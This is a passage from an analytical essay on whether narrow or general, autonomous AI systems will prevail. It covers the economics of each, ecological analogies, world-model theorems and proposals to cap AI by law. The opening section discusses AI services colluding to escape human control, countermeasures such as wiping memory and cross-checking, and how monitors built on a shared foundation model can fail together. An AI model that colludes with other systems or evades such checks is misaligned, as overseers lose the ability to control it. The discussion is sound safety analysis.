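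These programs had data only on prices and profits, so agents can learn to collude without broad understanding. But the programs colluded within the task they already had. To escape human control, agents would have to find partners with different skills and agree on a plan. That is much harder, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether narrow agents could do it.

Drexler argues that collusion is fragile and that designers can easily disrupt it by using diverse systems with competing roles. Participants in the 2023 discussion suggest that developers could erase each system's memory after every small task, have models from different companies check each other, and limit messages to a strict format that leaves little room to hide anything.

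These measures work less well if the services share a foundation model. Suppose two checking services each miss 5% of dangerous proposals. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same proposal 0.25% of the time. If half of each service's misses come from the same flaw in their shared foundation model, both will miss it at least 2.5% of the time, ten times as often. This can happen even if the services aren't colluding.

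### Failures that no component shows alone

Systems can also cause trouble together even when tests would find no flaw in any of them. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller always priced the book slightly below the other, at 0.9983 times the other's price. The second always charged 1.270589 times the first's price. Eisen guessed that the second seller didn't own a copy and would have to buy one to fill an order.

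Each rule gives a sensible price if the other seller's price is sensible. But every time both sellers updated, their prices rose by a factor of 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.27. Ten rounds took the higher price from $2.2 million to $23.7 million. If the second seller had used 1.001 instead, the factor would have been 0.9993, and both prices would have slowly fallen. An engineer who tested only the first seller's rule could not have told whether prices would rise or fall.

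Here at least the result was absurd enough for somebody to notice. A chain of services can also produce something that looks normal but that nobody has approved. Suppose an employer connects three services:

| Service | What it does | Cleared for |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt reader | turns photographs of receipts into lists of purchases | processing expenses |
| Health leaflet service | estimates from a list of purchases whether the shopper may be pregnant | offering leaflets to pharmacy customers who ask |
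| Rota planner | gives fewer shifts to staff who are likely to be absent | planning around booked holidays |

The employer sends staff receipts to the first service, the resulting lists to the second, and the second's estimates to the third. Together, the services cut the hours of employees who seem to be pregnant. None of them was cleared to do this, and it would be illegal in many countries. Yet each received the kind of input it was designed for and worked correctly.

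The errors also become more serious. Suppose 20 of the employer's 1,000 staff are pregnant, and the leaflet service identifies 80% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 16 pregnant staff and 49 who are not pregnant. In the pharmacy, those 49 mistakes would mean some unwanted leaflets, but in the chain they mean that people lose pay because of a condition they don't have. The leaflet service's error rate is the same in both places, so repeating its original test would not reveal the problem.

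A guardrail on each service probably wouldn't catch it either. Reading a receipt is harmless, and so is guessing which leaflet a customer might want. The final step looks like an ordinary change to the rota unless the guardrail can trace the source of the absence estimates. Somebody could label the health estimates as forbidden for employment decisions, but the rota planner would have to check the label and reject the data.

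## Why changing environments favour generality

In that chain, somebody put working services into conditions their developers had never planned for. Conditions can also change around a system that stays where it is. Ecologists have studied a similar problem since the 1960s, when they began asking why some species rely on one food or habitat while others use many.

### Specialists, generalists and the cost of breadth

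An organism's fitness is roughly how well it survives and reproduces in a given environment. The usual theory assumes that a generalist is less fit in each environment than the specialist adapted to it. If generalists were just as fit, they should have replaced the specialists long ago.

*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) showed that whether specialists or generalists do better also depends on how organisms encounter their environments. If a bird eats two kinds of seed every day, its gains from each add up, and doing badly on a rare kind matters little. But if one generation gets a wet year and the next a dry one, the gains multiply, because each year's population starts from the survivors of the last.

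Suppose a specialist scores 1.0 in state A and 0.2 in state B, a generalist scores 0.7 in both, and A occurs a share p of the time. If gains add up, the specialist does better when p + 0.2(1 − p) > 0.7, so A must occur more than 62.5% of the time. If gains multiply, the specialist does better when 0.2¹⁻ᵖ > 0.7, so A must occur more than about 78% of the time.

An example shows why the two differ. If each score is the share of a population that survives a year, and seven years in ten are A, the specialist has the better average, 0.76 against 0.7. But over the decade, the three bad years leave only 0.8% of the specialists alive (0.2³), while 2.8% of the generalists survive (0.7¹⁰).

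The gap widens as the specialist's bad years get worse:

| Specialist's score in B | Share of A it needs if gains add | Share of A it needs if gains multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62.5% | 78% |
| 0.02 | 69% | 91% |
| 0.002 | 70% | 94% |
| 0 | 70% | 100% |

When gains add, even total failure in B barely changes the answer, but when they multiply, a single year of total failure wipes out the lineage. Severe losses then favour generality much more than the averages suggest. Both cases occur with AI. A shop whose forecasting system has a bad week loses some money and can earn it back, but a fund whose trading system loses everything in a crash has nothing left to invest when the market recovers.

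Whether a species does better as a generalist also depends on how predictable its environment is. In another of Levins's models, a species has a fixed amount of fitness to divide among environments. If every individual meets the same reliable mix of environments, the species does best by putting all its fitness into the most common one. If conditions vary over time, it does best by dividing its fitness in proportion to how often each environment occurs. Levins concludes that uncertainty broadens niches, while diverse but certain environments produce specialists.

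A species can also become broad by containing several kinds of specialist. If half a population suits A and the other half suits B equally well, the population scores 0.6 in either state. It does worse than the generalist, which scores 0.7, but would do better than a generalist that scored 0.5.

Software owners can switch between specialists as conditions change, an option most organisms lack. In the example, an owner with one narrow system for each state would do better than the generalist if they picked the right system more than 62.5% of the time, or more than 78% if losses multiply. But this works only if somebody can identify the current state and has already built a specialist for it.

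### How much breadth costs in living things

*Is dietary or microhabitat specialization associated with environmental heterogeneity in horned lizards* lists experiments with viruses, bacteria, algae and insects in which variable conditions produced generalists and constant ones produced specialists. It is less clear whether the generalists' breadth came with disadvantages.

Fasanello, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Fluctuating selection facilitates the discovery of broadly effective but difficult to reach*, tested this with 448 lineages of brewer's yeast. For 50 days, or about 500 generations, some lineages grew in a constant amount of salt or copper and others in an amount that changed daily. They then measured how fast each lineage grew with no added chemical and with a dose near the lethal limit, and drew a line between the average results of the specialists for those two conditions. If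 a lineage from a fluctuating environment fell below the line, its breadth had slowed its growth.

| Lineages from fluctuating environments | Salt | Copper |
|---|---|---|
| Paid a clear cost | 58 (55%) | 46 (52%) |
| No clear cost or gain | 30 (29%) | 34 (39%) |
| Did clearly better than the line | 17 (16%) | 8 (9%) |

Breadth therefore usually involved a trade-off, but some generalists outcompeted specialists even in the specialists' own environment. In *Adaptation costs to constant and alternating polluted environments*, populations that had evolved in conditions alternating between uranium and salt were at least as fertile as those that had evolved with only one of them.

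Generalists may match specialists only for a time. Visher and Boots (2020), in *The problem of mediocre generalists*, review evidence that a poorly adapted organism can improve in several environments at once until it reaches a limit where gains in one mean losses in another. In one experiment they describe, generalists at first adapted to several foods as fast as specialists did, but later fell behind. A generalist can also lose ground without an inherent trade-off between environments. For example, natural selection maintains a gene for coping with drought only during droughts, so the gene can accumulate harmful mutations between droughts.

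General AI models often resemble the yeast that lost nothing by being generalists, because learning one task can help with another. Nobody knows whether these models are near a limit of the kind Visher and Boots describe. A company that can afford a larger model might also move the limit, which is much harder for a yeast cell.

Two recent results complicate the simple theory. *Competition constrains parasite adaptation to thermal heterogeneity* reports that fluctuating temperatures favoured generalists when a bacteria-killing virus was grown alone, but that growing it alongside a rival constrained this adaptation. In *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments*, McEnany and Good (2026) found mathematically that fluctuation can favour specialists. In very large populations where many mutations compete, a mutation with a strong trade-off can be 10 to 100 times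 more likely to take over than a generalist one with the same long-run average. A lineage that grows fast in a good spell produces more new mutations, and some of these help it persist when conditions worsen. The effect requires conditions to change slowly enough for one good spell to matter but fast enough that no mutation takes over within it.

### Does nature prefer narrow intelligence?

*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, a forum essay entered for a prize on the future of AI, claims that nature favours narrow intelligence. It says general intelligence was useful only once, when repeated ice ages rewarded the fastest adaptations.

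According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis in biology, a large brain helps an animal survive change because the animal can invent a new response without waiting for one to evolve. In 2005, Daniel Sol and colleagues examined more than 600 cases in which people had introduced birds to new places. Species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves, apparently because they were better at inventing new ways to feed.

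Other findings limit the hypothesis. John Drake found no link between brain size and success among introduced fish. Among lemurs and their relatives, Janneke van Woerden and colleagues found that species in more seasonal habitats had smaller brains, perhaps because a large brain is hard to sustain when food is scarce. Trevor Fristoe and colleagues confirmed in 2017 that bird species with larger brains have steadier populations when conditions vary. But the large brains had often evolved first and then allowed the birds to move into variable habitats, so variability did not necessarily produce them. Fristoe and Carlos Botero later found that birds which stay in cold, variable places all year tend to have either large brains or small ones. Small-brained birds such as grouse can get through the winter on coarse food that is always available.

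As the forum claim says, very few species have anything like human intelligence, but a species can be a generalist without being clever, and such species are common. *Generalist species drive microbial dispersion and evolution* classed 710 microbes as generalists and 545 as specialists, and estimated that the generalists split into new species 19 times as fast as the specialists. Counting species is also a poor way to judge which design is better. A forest has room for hundreds of specialised beetle species partly because each uses so little of it.

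A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and every child has to learn nearly everything from the beginning. A company, by contrast, can train a general model once and then copy it almost for free. The rarity of general intelligence in animals is therefore weak evidence that narrow AI will outcompete general AI.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent that makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. A causal model records which things influence which, and how strongly, so an agent can use it to predict the effects of an intervention. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received a treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, so to make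 good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent has to predict whether a path will be wet, and a sprinkler wets the path whenever it is on. An examiner announces that the sprinkler will be on with probability q and otherwise off, then slowly raises q. If the chance of rain is r, the path will be wet with probability q + (1 − q)r, and a good agent should switch its prediction from "dry" to "wet" when this probability reaches one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, then r must be 0.2. An agent that thought wet paths switched sprinklers on would not change its answer as q rose. With enough questions of this kind, the examiner can work out the whole model. If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may miss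 weak influences.

The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant part of the environment, and its decisions must not affect that environment. It also learns directly what has changed, whereas, as *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* points out, a real agent has to find out through its sensors. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since extended the result to agents whose decisions do affect their environment.

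The second theorem covers varied goals in an environment whose rules stay the same. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can see the full state of its environment and get from any state to any other. If the agent does reasonably well at all goals of up to n steps, its choices contain a model of how likely each action is to lead to each result.

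Suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens 70% of the time. An examiner gives it a choice of two goals: raise its left arm and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or raise its right arm and then have the door open more than k times. A competent robot will raise its right arm when k is 50 and its left when k is 90. It will switch arms when k is close to 70, which shows that it has learned roughly how often the door opens.

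If P is the true probability and δ is the largest share of the best possible success rate that the agent falls short by, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 7.5 percentage points when n is 101 and 0.75 points when n is 10,001. An agent that pursues only immediate results doesn't need such a model. Agents can also do well without learning about very unlikely events, much as Waymo's cars did despite their trouble with construction closures.

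Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the method on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random or see only part of their environment.

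Neither theorem shows that only a general system can be robust. The "world" in a world model can be as small as a warehouse, so a narrow robot that copes with every change there needs to understand the warehouse but not medicine or law. The theorems establish that somebody could reconstruct a world model from an agent's behaviour, but not that the agent consults one when it decides. They also don't show that ordinary training will produce such a model, because the training data may not reveal what causes what.

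Richens and Everitt also prove that a causal model is enough to find good decisions for any other objective in the same environment. A warehouse robot with a causal model of how people, shelves and doors affect one another could use it to keep the fire exit clear or to block it. Making a narrow system more robust may therefore give it abilities that its job doesn't require, which would be a drawback of the narrow-systems strategy.

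### Tracking a change or understanding it

The recency rule for flu coped with a new virus without a model of causes, but this doesn't contradict the argument, because the rule could adjust to its errors every week. Richens and Everitt's agent has to make good decisions before it has seen any results from the changed environment.

A shop can use the same kind of rule by ordering as many umbrellas as customers asked for last week. The rule works whether demand rose because of rain, fashion or a rival closing. Last week's demand is all the shop needs to know, the shop learns it quickly, and a single mistake costs little.

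Understanding causes also sometimes speeds up adaptation. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compares two models of a cause and its effect, one with the correct causal direction and one with the direction reversed. The correct model adapted much faster when something changed the cause, because only one part of it needed updating. But when something changed the effect, the reversed model was consistently faster in some cases.

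Last week's figure won't help the shop's owner decide whether to open a second branch or start repairing umbrellas, however quickly it arrives. These are new kinds of task, so the owner needs either a system that can already do them or time to build one. In *Cultural selection shapes network structure*, a simulation of people learning skills from one another, populations of specialists took longer to adjust than populations of generalists when conditions began to reward the opposite approach. Newcomers kept learning the skills that everyone already had and rarely copied new ones.

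A narrow system can cope with a lot of change in a quantity it already measures. If mistakes are too harmful for trial and error, it also needs a model of cause and effect in its niche. Breadth becomes valuable when nobody can predict what the next task will be.

### Holding the environment steady

The third option is to stop the environment from changing. Factories have done this for more than a century. Engineers fence off a robot, bolt it to a level floor and deliver each part to the same place at the same angle, so the robot can repeat one movement without understanding anything. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this "enveloping" and gives the dishwasher as an example. Engineers put simple machinery in a box designed around it instead of building a robot that washes up at the sink as people do. A person still has to load the dishwasher, a task that the general models controlling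 a simulated humanoid almost never completed.

*Evolution in a Changing Environment* (Baronchelli, Chater and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar result from a model of evolution. The best design for a specialist changes with the environment, while the generalist's design works equally well throughout. However, specialists can dominate the population if some feature of the environment is stable enough.

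In the earlier example, a small increase in stability may be enough to favour the specialist. When gains multiply, the generalist wins if state A occurs 70% of the time, but the specialist wins if engineers can raise that to 80%. Engineers could instead make state B less harmful. If a safe fallback raised the specialist's score in state B from 0.2 to 0.5, the specialist would win whenever state A occurred more than about 49% of the time.

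Keeping an environment stable takes resources, though, and can make later changes harder. A car factory built around one model may have to stop for weeks to retool for the next. Some environments are also shared by too many people for anyone to control. A company can put a fence around its own robots, but it can't close a freeway to other drivers or stop its competitors from changing what customers expect.

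## Why competition favours general and autonomous systems

A competitor can outdo a narrow system by offering a system that does more kinds of work or needs less supervision. This puts pressure on companies to make their systems broader and more autonomous, but a company can give in to one pressure while resisting the other. Waymo, for example, has built autonomous taxis that can only drive.

### Breadth: one model for many jobs

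Besides sharing one training cost among many tasks, the developer of a general model can gain from scale. *Train Once, Deploy Many*, by the research group Epoch AI, expresses the gain as a formula:

output = constant × I × Tᶜ

T is the computing power used to train a model, I is the computing power used to run copies of it, and c measures how far extra training reduces the computing needed to do a given amount of work. Epoch AI estimates that c is about 1, with a lot of uncertainty. If so, a company that doubles its stock of chips can double both T and I and get four times the output.

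The formula can show how much output a company might lose by dividing work among narrow models, though Epoch AI doesn't make this comparison itself. Suppose a company splits its computing equally among ten separate models. Each gets a tenth of the computing for training and a tenth for running, so with c = 1 it produces a hundredth of what a single model would, and all ten together produce a tenth. This assumes that general training helps each task as much as training on that task alone. If nothing carried over from one task to another, the single model's training would in effect be split ten ways too, and it would have no advantage.

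Epoch AI expects that for any given task, more training eventually stops improving performance. A model that sorts emails into five folders may reach that point early, in which case a general model's extra training would not help it sort them better.

Customers face a different calculation because someone else has already paid to train the general model. As an invented example, suppose a specialised model costs a company $40,000 a year to build and maintain, plus 0.1 cents per request, while a general model costs $2,000 a year to set up for the same task, plus 2 cents per request.

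| Requests per year for one task | Specialised model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $40,010 | $2,200 |
| 2 million | $42,000 | $42,000 |
| 10 million | $50,000 | $202,000 |

The specialised model becomes cheaper above two million requests, which is the difference in fixed costs ($38,000) divided by the difference in cost per request (1.9 cents). If the price of the general model fell to 0.2 cents per request, the break-even point would rise to 38 million requests.

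Most organisations have a few frequent tasks and many occasional ones. Suppose this company has one task with 10 million requests a year and 49 tasks with 10,000 each. Using specialised models for every task would cost about $2 million a year, while using the general model for every task would cost $310,000. The cheapest option, at $158,000, is to use a specialised model for the most frequent task and the general model for the rest. Specialised models can therefore still compete in this market, but the company uses a general system as well.

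The table also leaves out tasks that nobody has thought of yet. An employee who wants to translate a single complaint from Finnish can ask a general assistant if the company has one, but will not wait for somebody to build a narrow model for the task.

### What companies use

Large companies mostly buy general models. *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, a survey of chief information officers by the venture capital firm a16z, found that 78% were using OpenAI's models in production and 44% were using Anthropic's. More than a third preferred proprietary models to open ones, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. They said this was because proprietary models improve faster, they had few AI specialists of their own, and they worried about data security.

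In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied how companies build AI agents. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents that were in use or on trial and collected survey answers covering 86 agents. Seventeen of the 20 agents ran on closed models, and 14 used a model without training it further. Teams said that fine-tuning takes a lot of work and requires costly retraining whenever the underlying model changes.

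General models also bring maintenance problems. One team had to keep an old model running beside the new one because upgrading broke its agents, whose instructions and tests had been written for the old model's behaviour. Many systems use several models anyway, including 59% of the 22 for which the survey had an answer. Some of the teams interviewed had paired a specialised chemistry model with a general one that did the reasoning.

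The split in usage between small and large models is harder to measure. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to hundreds of models. Among open-weight models, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share to larger ones during the year to November 2025. But people often run small models on their own computers, where OpenRouter can't count them, and Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that total use of small models may have grown. A Mozilla.ai blog post, *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, makes the same objection but has no figures for local use.

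Download counts give nearly the opposite picture. *The ATOM Report* (2026) lists these totals:

| Model | Parameters | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 2 billion | 206.8 million |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 152.4 million |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 108 million |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 37.8 million |

The last of these was the most downloaded model with between 100 and 250 billion parameters. But downloads measure use poorly, because one copy of a large model on a company's server may answer thousands of people. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) prefer downloads to OpenRouter's figures, which they consider skewed by its limited selection of models and users, but they warn that automatic software keeps downloading old models that nobody really uses.

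Neither measure shows how many people choose narrow systems, since all four models in the table are small or large versions of a general model. Longpre and colleagues come closer with data on downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Before late 2022, about three quarters of downloads were of models that classify text and images or convert them into numbers for comparison. Many of these do a single job, such as finding objects in a picture. Such models still account for many of the site's all-time downloads, but models that generate text, images and video have since taken a growing share.

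More recent evidence suggests that price matters a lot. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026), a piece of investor research, reports that developers are increasingly replacing expensive models with cheaper open ones for easier tasks. The cheaper models are also general. The report puts Chinese open models at more than half of OpenRouter's usage by June 2026, up from about 2% in mid-2025. The 2% figure looks too low, since Aubakirova and colleagues measured an average of 13% over the year to November 2025, but the rise is probably real.

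### Autonomy: the cost of waiting for a person

Drexler expected task-focused systems to remain competitive with general agents. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools, partly because people want results rather than advice, which makes agents more useful. He says agents can also become more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from.

The first argument is about speed. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if one step takes a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/h times faster. Gwern applies this to a trading program whose human supervisor accounts for half of the time each decision takes. However fast the program becomes, the firm can at most double the speed of its decisions.

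Suppose the program and the supervisor each take ten seconds:

| Program's speed | Time with the supervisor | Time without | Gain from removing the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 2 times faster |
| 10 times faster | 11 seconds | 1 second | 11 times faster |
| 100 times faster | 10.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 101 times faster |

The last column matters most for competition. As the software gets faster, keeping the supervisor slows decisions by a larger factor, even though the supervisor works as fast as before. The firm could compromise by having the supervisor check one decision in ten. With the fastest program, the average time would then be 1.1 seconds per decision, but nine decisions in ten would go unchecked.

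People may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which players use chess programs during the game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the program suggested moves and people picked among them. By about 2007, Gwern says, the human partner's mistakes, including slips of the mouse, decided more and more games.

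The speed argument is strong for trading but much weaker for ordinary office work. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 66% of the agents had minutes or longer to respond. Of the 20 agents they studied in depth, 15 could work in the background on tasks such as preparing insurance approvals for clinicians. Teams whose agents took minutes said this was still about ten times faster than people doing the same work. Having a person check the output of such agents costs wages, but a delay of a few minutes is unlikely to lose the customer.

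Companies kept people closely involved. In 68% of cases the agent took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 74% of the teams that described their testing relied on people to check the results. The teams limited their agents' autonomy to make them more reliable. Newer models can work unaided for much longer, so teams may well have loosened these limits since.

Other evidence from the same period does point towards more autonomy. On OpenRouter, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, grew from a negligible share of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. Aubakirova and colleagues also found that models were calling other software more often. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI companies are deliberately building agents because users want them and they excite investors. It adds that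 training a model to solve harder problems tends to make it more agent-like, even if nobody intends it.

### Does acting make a system more intelligent?

Gwern's second argument is that a system learns faster if it can choose its own data. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the lowest dose of a drug that kills a bacterium, to within a thousandth of the possible range. If it always tests the middle of the remaining range, each test halves what is left, so ten tests are enough (2¹⁰ = 1,024). If it tests doses at random, it will need about 2,000.

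Some skills are almost impossible to learn without acting. A large collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that only studied it would have no successes to learn from. A robot that can try its best guess and adjust will eventually learn to grip. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict human players' moves, and it became superhuman only after playing against itself.

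Gwern also points out that data from experts can be dangerously incomplete. Experts avoid the worst mistakes, so their records contain few examples of what happens after one. Even if a tool trained on those records only gives advice and never acts, its advice may be terrible as soon as something unusual happens.

This argument is persuasive about training, but it doesn't show that the finished system has to act by itself. AlphaGo learned by playing, but its owner could still have used it only to suggest moves to a person. Gwern also counts many internal choices as actions, such as which parts of an input a network gives the most weight. AlphaFold makes such choices but is still a tool. The argument is stronger where a system can learn only from its users. YouTube, for example, went from predicting which video someone would watch next to learning from how people responded to its recommendations.

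Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can never be worse than a tool. An agent can always choose only to report, as a tool does, and it can do better than a tool where acting helps.

The same reasoning fails for polynomials. A tenth-degree polynomial can copy a quadratic by setting eight coefficients to zero, but it predicted worse than the quadratic in Gigerenzer and Brighton's test because it had to estimate those coefficients from the data. An agent similarly has to find out when not to act.

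Gwern accepts this condition. The agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and enough time afterwards to make up for what it lost while learning. Suppose that interfering with a machine loses $1 on average, but the result of any single attempt varies by about $10 either way. The agent would need around 400 attempts to distinguish the average loss clearly from the noise, which would cost it about $400. That loss is trivial over a million such decisions, but an agent that makes only 200 may never learn, and a tool that leaves the machine alone will do better throughout.

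So agents should have their biggest advantage in jobs where feedback is plentiful and mistakes have minor consequences. The proof has little practical relevance to a small niche where mistakes have serious ones, although a model that had already learned from similar niches might need far fewer attempts.

In a different reply, the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build agents and doesn't insist on keeping a human in every loop. But he sees tools and agents as specialised for different work rather than competing for the same work. In his view, the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a very large model to predict fixed data. A chatbot like GPT-3.5 is then mostly a predictor, whose training took about 99.9% of the computing power, with a light adapter that makes it useful.

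Barak's description fitted the models of the time. Companies have since put much more of their training into reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that produce good results, so the predictor's share is probably smaller now. The reply also does little to answer Tallinn's worry about oracles, since a light adapter might be enough to turn a predictor into an agent.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

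*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, estimates how much an economy might gain from autonomous AI. It compares two imaginary economies, identical at the start, between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, it can do any human job by itself, and from some point between 2026 and 2030 it can also help increase its own numbers.

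The two economies produce output as follows:

Tool World: output = K⁰·³⁵ × (A × H)⁰·⁶⁵

Agent World: output = K⁰·³⁵ × (A × (H + ωN))⁰·⁶⁵

K is physical capital such as buildings and machines, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. ω is how many people's work each agent does, which Sytsma varies from 1 to 10. If there were as many agents as people and each did one person's work, the labour force would double. Output would rise by about 57% immediately (2⁰·⁶⁵ = 1.57), and by more as the capital stock grew to match.

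Technology improves through research, which gets harder as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher between 1.1 and 1.9 times as productive. In Agent World, each AI researcher can be worth up to 20 human researchers, and the number of AI researchers grows with the amount of computing hardware. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain numbers.

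| | Average yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Average output in 2045 (economy without AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World therefore grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, or 2.6 points in the median. By 2045 its average output is 3.55 times that of Tool World, though a few runs with explosive growth raise that figure a lot. At the median growth rates, Agent World would be only about 1.7 times as large (1.046²⁰ ÷ 1.02²⁰).

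Tools win in about 2% of the runs, by a very small margin. This happens when the agents are not much better than people and there is too little computing hardware to run many of them. The result depends most on how many agents a given amount of hardware can support. Sytsma varies this number by a factor of 1,000 and says there is no direct evidence for its value.

Most of the difference follows from how the two worlds are defined, as Sytsma acknowledges. The number of people limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World. The model may also understate the benefits of real tools, because its tools only speed up research. Software that let an accountant handle twice as many clients would add nothing directly to output in the model.

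The two worlds also differ in both autonomy and generality. Sytsma describes Tool World as having many narrow systems and Agent World as having artificial general intelligence. Neither world contains driverless taxis, which are autonomous but narrow, or oracles, which are general but only answer questions. The 3.8 points therefore don't measure how much growth an economy would lose by keeping its AI narrow but autonomous.

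Agent World is also free of accidents, because Sytsma assumes that developers have made agents safe. Sytsma then estimates that, to make up for slower growth, Tool World's safety and other benefits would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's output in 2025, depending on how much society dislikes risk. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar. Avoiding a 5% chance of a disaster that cost 60 years' output would be worth three years' output on average, which is more than the amount required. But the calculation stops in 2045, and the lost growth would keep adding up after that.

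The model doesn't include competing countries or companies, so it can show how large the gains might be, but not what happens when one competitor pursues them and another holds back. It does give some idea of the incentive to hurry. At a discount rate of 8%, if agents become able to multiply one year earlier, the gain is worth about 60% of a year's output in the median run.

### Reasons to choose something smaller or more limited

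Some commercial pressures, most obviously running cost, work against large general agents. One team in Pan and colleagues' study had so much routine maintenance work that a closed model would have been too expensive, so it fine-tuned an open one and ran it on chips the company already owned.

For most of the others, running a model cost almost nothing compared with the expert time it saved. Suppose an agent spends $2 on a job that would take an engineer half an hour, at a cost of $30. A specialised model that costs half as much to run saves $1 per job. That saving is gone if an engineer has to take over on more than one extra job in 30 because the specialised model failed.

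A company can also cut its bill by routing easy requests to a cheaper general model, as RouteLLM does. *LLMRank* (2025) found that models with fewer than 20 billion parameters were the best choice for 52.8% of the requests in a benchmark of recorded answers from 11 language models. These 11 models are old, but newer ones also differ greatly in price.

Speed matters most for systems that talk to people or control machines. In Pan and colleagues' study, four agents had a strict time limit. Three used models that their teams had trained further, and the fourth combined a closed model with techniques such as storing earlier results for reuse. Four cases are too few to generalise from, but it makes sense that a team would adapt its model when a customer is waiting on the phone.

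Privacy can favour either open or proprietary models. In the survey, 69% of agents handled confidential data, and some companies chose open models because regulations prevented them from sending sensitive data to anyone else. Others relied on a contract that forbids the supplier to train on their data, even for medical records. The Decoder reports that some of the information officers in a16z's survey gave data security as a reason to prefer proprietary models.

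A small general model can meet all three demands because it is cheap, fast, and able to run on a company's own computers. These pressures may therefore make AI systems smaller without making them much narrower.

Liability affects autonomy more directly. Gwern lists legal regulation, fear of rare disasters, and the worry that one fault or one hacker could affect a whole fleet at once among the things that could slow the adoption of agents. How much liability deters a company depends on how much of the harm it has to pay for. Suppose agents would earn a company an extra $10 million a year and cause other people $30 million of harm on average. If the company has to pay for only $1 million of that harm, it gains $9 million and will probably use them. If it has to pay for all of the harm, it loses $20 million and is better off with tools.

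Certification is the strongest force favouring narrow systems. A manufacturer that needs new evidence for every new use has a good reason to keep its product's purpose narrow and avoid changing it, which is hard with a general model that an outside supplier keeps updating. But this incentive exists only where someone requires the evidence. A company that uses AI to write advertisements doesn't need a certificate, so it will probably choose on price and convenience.

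## Proposals to keep AI narrow by law

If nobody requires a certificate, a developer that keeps its systems narrow may lose customers to one that doesn't. Advocates of narrow AI therefore want governments to set limits for every developer.

Suppose two rival companies each earn $10 billion a year if both build only narrow systems. If only one builds a general system, it earns $15 billion and the other earns $2 billion. If both do, competition reduces their earnings to $6 billion each. Each company earns more by building a general system whatever its rival does, but if both build one, each earns less than if neither had. A law against general systems can remove this incentive if the fine is large enough. A company that breaks the law while its rival complies gains $5 billion, so if inspectors catch half of all violators, the fine must be more than $10 billion.

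Aguirre (2025) argues in Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human* that governments would have to restrain companies and then agree to restrain one another, because a company can usually avoid a local ban by moving.

### Aguirre's legal measures

Aguirre wants to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at almost everything, and to manage the general systems that already exist. The plan would first require companies to report the computing behind any model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and that speed takes roughly 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.) Companies would start with good-faith estimates every quarter and later have to supply cryptographic proof. A model's total would include the computing that went into any model it was fine-tuned or distilled from.

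Governments would then cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP and operation at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. No model had reached the training cap when Aguirre proposed it in early 2025. A cluster of about 100,000 H100s running at 10²⁰ FLOP per second would reach it in 116 days.

Only a few companies make advanced chips and the machines that etch them, so Aguirre would enforce the caps through hardware. A chip could carry a licence for a limited amount of computing and stop working if the regulator didn't renew it. The regulator could also check where a chip is by timing its reply to a signed message. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 km away.

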